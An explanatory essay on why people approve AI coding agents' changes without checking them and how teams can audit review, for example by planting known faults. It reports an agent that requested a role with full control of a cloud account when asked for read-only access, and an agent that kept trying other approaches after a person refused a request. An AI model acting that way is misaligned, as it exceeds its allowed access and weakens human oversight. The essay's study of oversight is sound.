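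The figure also doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the text. In 41 of the 119 files, people deleted nothing after the agent's edit. Nadia's file would count the same way whether she had checked all five claims and found them correct or had only fixed a comma elsewhere on the page. Adding a missing warning would also count as deleting nothing. Yamasaki and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine additions or review discussions, and plan to look at comments and approvals next.

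Watanabe and colleagues provide more direct evidence that agents' documentation often needs work. Of the 214 revised pull requests in their study, 62 (29.0%) included documentation updates as part of the revision. In one case, an agent added code examples and clearer descriptions of settings to a project's documentation but left an outdated section in the installation instructions, which a later revision removed.

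Not all 62 pull requests represent mistakes by the agent. The category includes typing errors and comments in code, and a reviewer who asked for a new feature would also have needed a description of it. The rate may be different for current agents. The installation example is still a good reason to search for related passages, since the agent improved the page's wording but missed outdated information.

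### Wikipedia's machine-suggested links

Wikipedia has a longer record of people reviewing suggested changes to text. Since 2021, some newcomers have received a task called "Add a link", in which an algorithm marks words that could link to another article. The newcomer can answer yes, no or skip, and can give a reason for a no, according to *A Multilingual Entity Linking System for Wikipedia with a Machine-in-the-Loop Approach* (2021). The instructions in MediaWiki's *Help:Growth/Tools/Add a link* warn that the suggestions can be incorrect and advise skipping when unsure. Skipping lets newcomers who can't judge a suggestion say so without rejecting it.

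MediaWiki's *Growth/Personalized first day/Structured tasks/Add a link* describes a feature that suggests links to add to articles. Its developers chose links partly because a wrong one does little damage to an article. They tested two designs with ten people. Five saw the whole article, and five saw only the relevant paragraph, which many mistook for the complete article. In both groups, people paid less attention to the surrounding text as they worked through more suggestions. The developers chose the design that shows the whole article.

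A documentation diff has the same weakness as the isolated paragraph. Splitting text into claims may make it worse, since Nadia could confirm every sentence without noticing that one belongs in another chapter. She should read the whole finished page before she starts her list and again after the corrections.

Wikimedia published results for 27 May to 14 June 2021, the first weeks after launch on the Arabic, Czech, Vietnamese and Bengali Wikipedias. Users accepted 67.1% of 3,073 suggestions, rejected 23.4% and skipped 9.5%. The developers expected about three-quarters of the suggestions to be right, so careful reviewers would have rejected about as many as these users did. But the totals don't show whether the suggestions users rejected were the incorrect ones. Users who registered after the launch rejected only 15.2%, compared with 26.5% for those with older accounts.

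Other editors then checked the edits and, within 48 hours, reverted (undid) 28 of the 290 that new users had made with the suggestions (9.7%). A random half of new users had to find suitable links without help, and editors reverted 22 of their 63 edits (34.9%). For older accounts with suggestions, the rate was 5.1%. The random assignment makes the comparison between new users fairly convincing despite the small numbers. However, the revert rate is only a lower limit on the errors, because it doesn't count wrong links that nobody noticed within two days.

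About a third of the new users, 31 of 96, accepted every suggestion they saw. In *Add a link*, a page on Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator, the team had noted that such a pattern might mean people weren't applying judgment. It might also mean they had seen few suggestions. If each suggestion has a 75% chance of being right, independently of the others, a user who sees three has a 42% chance of seeing only right ones. None of the six new users who completed at least five sessions accepted everything, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny.

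In data from early 2022, 53.0% of the suggested links that users rejected on desktop computers were rejected because they were on words that almost everyone knows, and 26.7% because they led to the wrong article. A suggestion can therefore be accurate and still make a page worse. Nadia has to make the same kind of judgment about a manual, where ten true sentences on payment keys could make the one instruction that support staff need hard to find.

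English Wikipedia introduced the task more slowly, at its editors' request. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the task creates extra work for patrollers, the volunteers who check recent edits. It reached all newer registered editors there on 3 September 2025. In the month before, 82.9% of edits by registered users with at most 100 edits were still in place after 48 hours, compared with 83.7% in the month after, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Product Analytics*. These figures cover all the users' edits, not only links, and there was no control group, so they show at most that the wider release did no obvious harm.

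### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

English Wikipedia allows newcomers to approve machine-suggested links but prohibits experienced editors from adding AI-written prose. At first, the guideline of 24 November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, only prohibited using large language models to create new articles from scratch. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that volunteers accepted a wider ban on 20 March 2026, after AI-related problems had been overwhelming editors for months. The wider ban covers both generating and rewriting article content. NDTV's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Text In Articles Over 'Core Content Policy' Violations* gives the vote as 40 to 2, and IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) described the ban as current in October.

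Wikipedia's page on large language models describes the rule as a near-blanket ban, but there are two exceptions. Editors may use AI to help translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. They may also use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The page treats this copyediting as different in kind from rewriting.

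Even copyediting needs a fact check. The guideline, as quoted by NDTV, warns that a model can change the meaning of a text until the cited sources no longer support it. In the shop's manual, an agent might shorten "the provider usually answers within ten seconds" to "the provider answers within ten seconds". The diff would look like a small improvement in style, but the new sentence would be false on every busy evening, when the provider takes longer.

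The ban isn't a good model for every software team. Wikipedia's volunteers have to trace claims on any subject to published sources, and they can't require a stranger to explain a paragraph, whereas Joel can run the payment client and Hanna has to answer his questions. But the contrast with the link task suggests that how much freedom an agent gets should depend on how much a person must know to check one accepted suggestion. Reading two articles is usually enough to check a link, but checking Nadia's five sentences required a search of the code, two tests, the provider's documentation and help from a colleague.

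The guideline also warns against relying on style to identify AI-written text. Some people write like a language model, so editors need more evidence than style before they impose sanctions, and they should consider whether the text complies with the content policies. Nadia can likewise judge the sentence about failed payments by whether it is true, which she would need to know even if Hanna had written it.

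### Which checks a program can do

Software can check claims whose answers it can look up. It can open every link, search the code for every option the page mentions, and compare version numbers. It can also run examples. Python includes doctest, which runs the examples in a text and reports any whose output differs from the output shown. When the automated tests include such a tool, some false sentences do make a test fail.

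A team can prevent other errors by storing each fact in one place. The shop could have its manual take the retry limit directly from the code whenever it builds the page, so the number of retries would always be right. The maximum wait would still go out of date unless someone recognised that it depends on the retry limit and gave the program the calculation.

Checking that a source exists is also much easier than checking what it supports. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* (Neisler, 2024) evaluates a prompt that Wikimedia tested on newcomers whose text lacked a reference. In its review *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, describes spot-checking their work in 2025, mainly to see whether the citations were real. Both checks are worthwhile, because an invented source is a serious fault. Yet the agent's unsupported sentence about late requests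 could pass both if it carried a working link to the provider's real documentation.

An AI system could compare the manual with the code and list possible contradictions. It might well find the false sentence about failed payments, since the evidence is in the repository. It would have more trouble with the deleted warning, because the warning's importance depends on what support staff do after a payment fails. Nadia knows that many customers phone within a minute and want to order again immediately.

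To catch such deletions, the shop can still use a simple program that searches removed lines for words such as "before", "never", "unless" and "do not", and requires Nadia's approval if it finds any. It would raise some false alarms and miss warnings that are worded differently, but it would have flagged the line about the provider's records.

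## Why people approve changes they have not checked

Joel and Nadia found the agent's mistakes by checking its work against something independent of it, such as the provider's documentation or a test of their own. Someone who skipped those steps would have seen passing tests, a tidy diff and a summary that described retries as now safe. They could easily have approved the change and sincerely believed they had reviewed it properly.

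People approve changes they have not checked for several reasons, which call for different remedies. A break helps a tired reviewer but not one misled by the summary. Studies often can't separate the causes completely, because a reviewer can be tired, misled and in a hurry at the same time.

### How many planted faults people catch

Researchers can measure how well people check by planting known faults and counting those that reviewers miss. Few such experiments exist for AI-written code, and Rahman and colleagues list controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among the research still needed.

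The study closest to real work with an agent is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a fault that made the supplied checks fail in another two, and contained a fault that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

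Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults that the checks missed, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where participants also missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the task description wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards making such a check.

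| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. The table suggests that laziness explains only a few of the misses, since people nearly always did some extra checking. Often they reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code, without saying what might be wrong. In five cases the evidence was on the screen, but the participant didn't understand what it meant.

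Programming skill seemed to help, as the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of these faults and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The 39% isn't a general catch rate for reviewers. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and the participants had requested the code themselves, so their position was closer to Hanna's than to Joel's. They also saw a faulty solution in four of the six tasks, which gave them more reason to be on guard than a reviewer who sees one faulty change a month.

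### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and to check less as a result. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis draws on research on automation in other critical fields to describe two kinds of error that follow from it. An error of commission is accepting a wrong suggestion, as Joel would have done if he had accepted the line that creates a new key for every retry. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system didn't point out, which would have happened if he had overlooked the refund code, since nobody had mentioned it.

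Passing checks can encourage people to approve a change without examining it further. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that they "assumed the solution was correct" when the test cases and compulsory checks passed. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, tried it, and found that the program failed.

Automated reviewers may also lead people to overlook things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews shifted expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save time. This fits the idea that people look where the system points, although the serious faults may have been hard to find anyway.

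Many programmers in Rahman and colleagues' survey said they distrust AI-written code, so trust alone does not explain why they approve it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested how reviewers respond when they believe that an AI system wrote the code. They gave 32 practitioners from 20 organisations four short Python files to review. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They showed the label on each of these passages to only some participants, to separate the effect of the label from the quality of the code.

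An eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between resting points. Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The increase was 60%, or about 15 seconds, for one complex 25-line passage, but negligible for very short passages. The length of the jumps didn't change. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of detailed reading, and conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without scanning it more thoroughly. Many participants believed they had been more thorough.

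The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't assess whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped reviewers find faults. The length of eye movements is also an indirect measure of care, because a reviewer who stares at one difficult condition for ten seconds may be thinking hard about it.

In the interviews, the label meant different things to different people, so a team can't assume that a label will make everyone more careful. A game developer said that odd complexity suggests a reason when a person wrote the code, but just looks strange when an AI did. A test manager expected fewer logical errors from AI than from people, and paid little attention to the labelled code unless there was time to spare.

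### Fluent text and persuasive explanations

Readers often take clumsy writing, such as a vague name or a confused comment, as a sign that the programmer may not have understood the problem. Spinellis points out that a language model generates text that looks plausible whether or not it is correct. Its faulty code may therefore lack these signs.

Spinellis also argues that writing code by hand tests programmers' understanding, because they usually can't make a non-trivial change to a program they don't understand. Approving a change doesn't require that understanding. People also tend to overestimate how well they could explain a mechanism. Spinellis takes this finding from a psychology study that asked students about devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and he himself suggests that it applies to code.

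*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. One function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, each only once. A wrong assertion for it looked reasonable but required the result to keep duplicates, so it would reject the correct answer if the first list contained a shared number twice.

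The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about as good as guessing. They were equally confident about both, at around 4 out of 5. When ten programmers thought aloud during similar tasks, they often compared the parts of an assertion directly with the documentation, which can miss a fault in how the parts fit together.

The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI-written errors are harder to spot than other errors. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but programmers wouldn't necessarily find the remaining ones more easily.

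An explanation can also mislead by influencing what the reviewer looks for. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to judge later information against what came first. The agent's summary could have led Joel to check only that every request had a unique key.

Kaufman and colleagues also varied the explanations that came with the assertions. Some explanations were accurate, others were too strict, too loose or wrong, and some assertions had no explanation. Overall, explanations didn't improve the programmers' judgment. With a poor explanation, the odds of a correct judgment were 42% lower than with an accurate one. Poor explanations also raised the programmers' average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation.

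This is good evidence that a bad explanation does harm. It is weaker evidence for anchoring, because the experiment compared the quality of explanations, not the order in which people read them. Joel's habit of writing down what a change should do before he reads the summary is still sensible, since it takes him a minute and gives him something to compare the summary with.

### Rare faults and tired reviewers

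A reviewer who has checked thirty changes and found nothing wrong will expect to find little wrong with the next one. Fatigue is a separate problem, because attention declines with effort whatever the reviewer has found. A night's sleep should help with fatigue, but it probably will not make the reviewer expect faults again.

Much of the theory here comes from other fields. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation in which people monitored reliable systems less closely. They also cite Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which pointed out that people who only supervise a system lose the experience they need when it fails. Some comparisons with other fields are less well supported. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, liken reviewers' habits to those documented for aviation checklists, but both papers they cite at that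 point are about software tools.

Permission prompts produce the longest runs of approvals because a coding agent may ask dozens of times a day to run a command. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

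That figure doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with. Hanna might reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

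These figures come from a vendor, Anthropic, which published them to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured, and they worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own files were at risk might well be more careful. The result is also weak evidence about code review, where Joel can spend twenty minutes on a diff.

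The decline during the session may be due to the time the testers had spent working or to the roughly fifty harmless commands they had seen by the fiftieth prompt.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 faults that the checks had missed when the fault came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. This seems to reflect expectation more than fatigue, since one short task is unlikely to exhaust anyone. A single success appears to have been enough to restore participants' trust in the agent. However, only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the finding suggestive.

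### Pressure to keep work moving

Approving a change finishes the job, while rejecting it creates more work for the reviewer and often annoys someone. If a colleague is waiting and orders failed again last night, the reviewer has a strong incentive to find the change acceptable.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep going rather than from growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had stayed within the intended limit. People who have had that experience may reasonably wonder what refusing achieves.

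Knowing the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people check what they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, found that 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking passwords and other secrets. Yet among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The 65 developers who worked on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions this way more often than the other respondents for six of the seven types of action, though they may have had other safeguards, such as a test machine where mistakes do little damage.

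Experiments on time pressure itself are harder to find. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. In this study, 37 students each reviewed six changes to a Java program for drawing charts, and the researchers labelled each change as high or low priority. The label affected how long the students took and how much visual effort they made, but not whether they accepted a change. The students also rated high-priority changes as better, even though the researchers had controlled for quality.

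So an "urgent" label alone may not lead people to approve bad code. But the students had no colleague waiting for an answer, which is probably a large part of the pressure at work. Priority changed how they reviewed, yet they didn't report that it had influenced them, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask reviewers why they approved something.

### When an approved action does damage

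Some users let their agents act without asking, a setting often called "YOLO mode". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Otherwise, users would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, a prompt gave the user too little information to make a proper decision. One involved the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine because many Python projects have an installation script with that name. The prompt doesn't show what the script contains, so a user who approves the command allows whatever code is inside to run.

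The approval was careless in that the user could have opened the script first. But a tool that shows only the command, and repeats the same prompt many times an hour, makes careless approval likely. The person who designed the prompt shares responsibility for the result, much as Mira would if she gave Joel two hours to review thirty diffs.

Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role that would have given full control over the whole cloud account, and auto mode blocked the command. A person reviewing the command might well have thought it matched their request unless they knew what the role allowed.

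The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison can't show that manual approval caused the difference, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, the sample contained only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

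All of these cases concern permission to act, so the damage could happen before anyone had a diff to review. A team has more chances to notice a bad merge, but it can also stay in the program for months.

### Relying on the other reviewers

When several people share a duty, each may do less because the others are there. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. For example, Joel might assume that Hanna has tested the change, while Hanna assumes that Joel will look closely at anything involving payments. Both might assume that the automated reviewer would have reported an obvious fault. The pull request would then show three participants even though none of them had properly checked the change.

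None of the experiments described above can test this, because each participant decided alone. There is evidence, though, on who takes part in reviews. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues analysed 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) and found that 61.4% had no review. They then compared agents' and people's pull requests in repositories that had both.

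| Pull requests | Number | Reviewed | Of those reviewed: by AI only | By people only | By both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all repositories | 33,596 | 38.6% | 58.8% | 10.1% | 31.1% |
| By agents, repositories with both kinds | 9,616 | 71.1% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 34.3% |
| By people, repositories with both kinds | 5,574 | 65.5% | 52.9% | 25.2% | 21.9% |

Most agents' pull requests went without review overall, but in the second comparison they received reviews slightly more often than people's did. The results differ because the two comparisons cover different repositories. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves 23,980 agents' pull requests in repositories with no human-written ones in the sample, and about 74% of those had no review. Some of these repositories may be projects where one person runs the agent and merges its work without a colleague to review it. Repositories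 with both kinds of pull request are more likely to have a team and an established review process.

People reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, counting every pull request and including reviews in which AI systems also took part. The last three columns show that reviews by people alone were much rarer for agents' pull requests (8.1% against 25.2%), but the main difference is that an AI reviewer more often took part alongside a person.

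That could still make people less careful, though participation figures can't show whether it does. The comments suggest that people play a different role when the pull request comes from an agent. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 25.9% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Most of the other comments fall into a broad category that includes detailed criticism as well as remarks such as "thanks" and "done", so they don't prove that anyone checked the code.

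A missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the change, because the person who started the agent may have read all of it before merging and left no record.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable share for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Such a change has had human review if that developer counts as a reviewer, but no independent review if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether the rate of independent review is higher or lower for agents' pull requests than for people's.

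### When a quick approval is reasonable

Some quick approvals make sense. Silent approval was routine at Google before coding agents existed. A reviewer who knows the code may need only a minute for a small change. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' research said they checked less when little was at stake, which the researchers accept can be reasonable.

A rough calculation shows why some changes are not worth checking. A check is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the time it takes. To estimate that harm, multiply the chance of a fault by the chance that the check will catch it and by the harm the fault would do. Suppose one change in a hundred has a fault, and a twenty-minute check would catch half of them. If a spelling mistake in the manual takes ten minutes to fix later, the check saves three seconds on average. If a payment fault leads to 100 hours of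 refunds and repairs, the check saves half an hour on average, so it is worthwhile for the payment change but not for the spelling.

People may also approve more quickly because they have seen that an agent's work is good. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, using data from January to July 2025. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of their records to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories declined over that period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

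Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers had become used to agents' code and inspected it less. They argue that someone whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect just as carefully, whereas these reviewers wrote fewer comments. But careful reviewers also write less when there is less to criticise. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that pull request size doesn't explain the trend, but it draws on the same dataset and can't determine whether code quality does.

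Agarwal and colleagues found a seemingly opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that developers merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% typical of people's pull requests. Both trends could be real if more changes now get a reviewer but each reviewer approves more readily.

Whether Joel's own trust is justified depends on how he acquired it. Suppose he has carefully checked 50 similar changes and found no faults. If 6% of such changes were faulty, he would still find none in 50 about one time in twenty, so his checks are some evidence that the agent is reliable, but they don't show that it is safe for payments. If he only skimmed the changes and would have noticed four faults in ten, he would be just as likely to find none with a fault rate of 15%. He may feel equally sure in both cases. Later complaints might show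 him that he was wrong, but a customer who is charged twice has to notice and report it, and someone has to trace the second charge to a change Joel approved months ago.

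## Measuring whether review is real

A complaint about a double charge is a late and unreliable sign that Joel didn't read what he approved. Mira, who controls the reviewers' workload, would like to know sooner, but the repository doesn't record what a reviewer checked. An auditor can count what reviewers visibly do, question them about changes they approved, or plant faults and count how many they find.

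### Seven measures and their blind spots

| Measure | What it can't show | How people can improve the figure without reviewing better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes with any human review | Whether the reviewer read the change | Click "approve" on everything |
| Comments per change | Whether a comment took any thought | Write "looks good" or remark on spacing |
| Time open, compared with the size of the diff | How long anyone spent reading | Open the page and approve after lunch |
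| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers are strict or the proposals are bad | Reject harmless changes |
| Changes made after approval | Whether the late lines did any harm | Put them in a new pull request |
| Reverts | Faults that nobody noticed | Repair a fault with another change and never undo the first |
| Whether the approver can explain the change a week later | Whether they understood it when they approved it | Study it the evening before |

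Even counting the share of changes that a human reviewed takes some work. Duma and colleagues had to remove 1,044 pull requests from the human-written group in their data because automated accounts or agents had produced them. They also tried to separate serious criticism from remarks such as "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), but gave up because they couldn't find a consistent way to tell them apart. An auditor with a few hundred comments can read them instead of using a program to sort them.

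Time open is also misleading, because it is only an upper limit on how long a reviewer spent reading the change in the pull request. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) uses one rule to flag a review as "sleeping" if the decision takes more than two days, and another to flag changes of more than 500 lines. Those rules find delays and oversized changes, but a pull request that waited two days may have had two minutes of attention. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* points out that engineers sometimes don't react because they don't know anyone is waiting for them. If Joel approves 800 lines ninety seconds after Hanna opens the pull request, he can't have read them there, though he may have read them on her screen that morning.

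A 2% rejection rate could mean that the agent rarely makes bad proposals or that the reviewers aren't reviewing carefully. To tell which, the auditor needs to know how many of the proposals were bad.

### Approvals without a comment

Many teams will find that most of their approvals have no comments, as was the case at Google before coding agents. Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün found comment-free reviews in 64.7% of pull requests from five large software projects (*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, ICSME 2024). When they checked reviews by hand, they found superficial reviews, which they call "LGTM smells", 3.5 times as often among comment-free reviews as among commented ones.

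Even with that ratio, a lack of comments doesn't prove that a review was careless. If one in ten reviews with comments were superficial, about a third of those without comments would be superficial too, and the rest would be sound.

Pull requests approved without comments also had more late commits (changes added after approval), but people didn't reopen the related issues (the bug reports or requests behind a change) significantly more often. Perhaps approving without comment did little harm. Reviewers may also save their comments for difficult changes, in which case the pull requests without comments would look good even if reviewers had read them carelessly.

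A second figure from that period comes from a vendor, Graphite. *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* covers pull requests merged since January 2023 by active users of Graphite's review tool. Reviewers approved 46% of them without any comment, and another 19% had fewer than three words of review. This 65% total measures something different from the 64.7%, so it doesn't confirm that figure.

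More recent figures suggest that people now comment less on pull requests, whether or not AI use is traceable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests up to June 2026 with those from the first quarter of 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written ones. People reviewed roughly 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use throughout, but their comments per thousand changed lines on these fell to 46% of the early level. On pull requests with traceable AI use, the rate fell to 36% of that level. According to the paper, this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. Longer changes could also explain part of the drop, because three comments on a diff that has doubled in length count as half the rate. An auditor should therefore report the number of comments and the number of changed lines separately.

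### Asking the approver a week later

An auditor can learn more from a ten-minute conversation with Joel than from a count. The auditor picks a change that Joel approved the week before, gives him the diff without the agent's summary, and asks a question that has an answer checkable against the code, such as what happens if the provider responds after the sixth timeout. The auditor should choose the change after the approval and give no notice, because otherwise Joel could prepare or have an AI system write his answers.

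A good answer shows that someone at the shop understands the payment client now, which is one of the things the shop wants from review. It is weaker evidence that Joel reviewed the change carefully last week, because he might be working out the answer from the diff as he speaks. A bad answer is ambiguous too, since people forget code they read carefully. If Joel wrote down what he checked when he approved the change, the auditor can compare his answer with his notes.

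### Why few reverts prove little

Suppose the shop merges 200 agent-written changes in one quarter and 600 in a later quarter, after switching to a better agent. The number of defective changes that get past the reviewers is the number of changes, times the share that are defective, times the share of defective changes that reviewers miss.

| | Earlier quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 200 | 600 |
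| Defective | 5%, or 10 changes | 1%, or 6 changes |
| Catch rate | 50% | 30% |
| Faults that escape | 5 | 4.2 |
| Escapes per 100 changes | 2.5 | 0.7 |

The escape rate per change has fallen by almost three-quarters, so customers are better off and Mira has reason to be pleased. All of the improvement came from the agent, which now introduces fewer faults per change. Reviewers stop a smaller share of the faults than they used to.

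The difference matters when the agent gets worse, for example because an update makes it less suited to the shop's code. If 5% of 600 changes were defective again, 30 would be faulty. Reviewers would miss 15 of them at the old catch rate and 21 at the new one.

Revert counts reveal even less. Suppose someone notices half of the escaped faults within the quarter, reverts half of those, and fixes the other half with further changes. The shop would then record about one revert per quarter. A flat or low revert rate could mean good review, good proposals with poor review, or faults that nobody has found yet.

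### How airports and Stack Overflow plant faults

To calculate a catch rate, the auditor has to know how many faults there were. Counting only the known faults makes the rate too high. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes a study of an IBM system in which inspection found 82% of the defects that anyone found in the released product. If 100 defects had been found and another 50 had stayed hidden, the true rate would have been 55%. A planted or "seeded" fault avoids this problem because the auditor knows it is there.

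Airports have done this for a quarter of a century. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that new baggage scanners in the United States would randomly show security staff fictional images of guns and other threats, and record their responses. Officials hoped this would make screeners more diligent. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the technique, called threat image projection. The machine adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then gets a message saying whether they found it, missed it or raised an alarm when no image had been added.

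The best evidence that such scores reflect how well screeners find real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items, and screeners who did better on the projected images were more likely to find those too. Screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so a score of 90% on projected images doesn't mean that a screener stops 90% of threats.

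Unrealistic images may be part of the reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of a sample of projected images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to recognise the flaws, they can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, tests the volunteers who review its posts and suggested edits. Some had been approving everything, according to Meta Stack Exchange's *What is the purpose of this test?*, so the site now mixes "review audits" with known answers in among the real reviews. For posts, the audits reuse examples that moderation or votes have already marked as very bad or very good. For suggested edits, a program inserts random words that may look useful at first glance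 but make no sense. Reviewers who fail an audit get an explanation, and those who fail repeatedly can lose their review rights for days or longer.

Inserting random words is an easy way to find people who aren't reading at all. It wouldn't test whether Nadia checks claims, because she could notice random words and still miss the agent's false sentence about failed payments, which makes sense when read.

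The audits also show that bad test items can make good reviewers look careless. On Meta Server Fault, which serves a sister site for system administrators, a participant reported that reviewers were failing more than half of one type of audit. When that person graded the same reviews by hand, over 90% passed. Stack Exchange lets reviewers dispute an audit in public and treats spotting a bad one as a sign of attention. A software team should also let its reviewers dispute test items.

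### Planting faults in a software team

The auditor starts with faults from the team's own history. The agent's first payment client, with the key inside the loop, is an excellent seed for another service because the fault is realistic and passes the tests. But if the auditor uses only faults that reviewers once caught, the audit will be too easy. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* builds a benchmark by tracing confirmed bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them, including bugs found only after the merge. The best automated reviewer in that study found a smaller share of the bugs discovered after the merge than of those people had caught in review, which suggests that the later discoveries are harder to catch. A team can trace its own post-merge bugs in the same way.

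*First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment on how a file's position affects review, planted two unrelated faults so that participants wouldn't concentrate on one. The auditor should vary the type and position of the faults for the same reason. Some faults should be omissions, like the missing warning in the manual. A colleague then confirms that each fault is real and that a reviewer could find it with the information available. The description, the account that opens the pull request and the linked task should all look ordinary, or reviewers will learn to spot the test.

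The auditor has to make sure that no seeded fault reaches customers. The team can require a final automated check that runs on every pull request after approval, always fails for those on the auditor's private list, and passes the rest. This blocks the merge without a "do not merge" note, which would reveal the test. The team first removes administrators' right to bypass the check and tests it with a harmless change. Because tests and preview sites may run code before approval, the seeded faults must also be harmless when run. Once a reviewer has decided, the auditor closes the pull request, labels it and deletes its branch so that no colleague or agent later copies the code.

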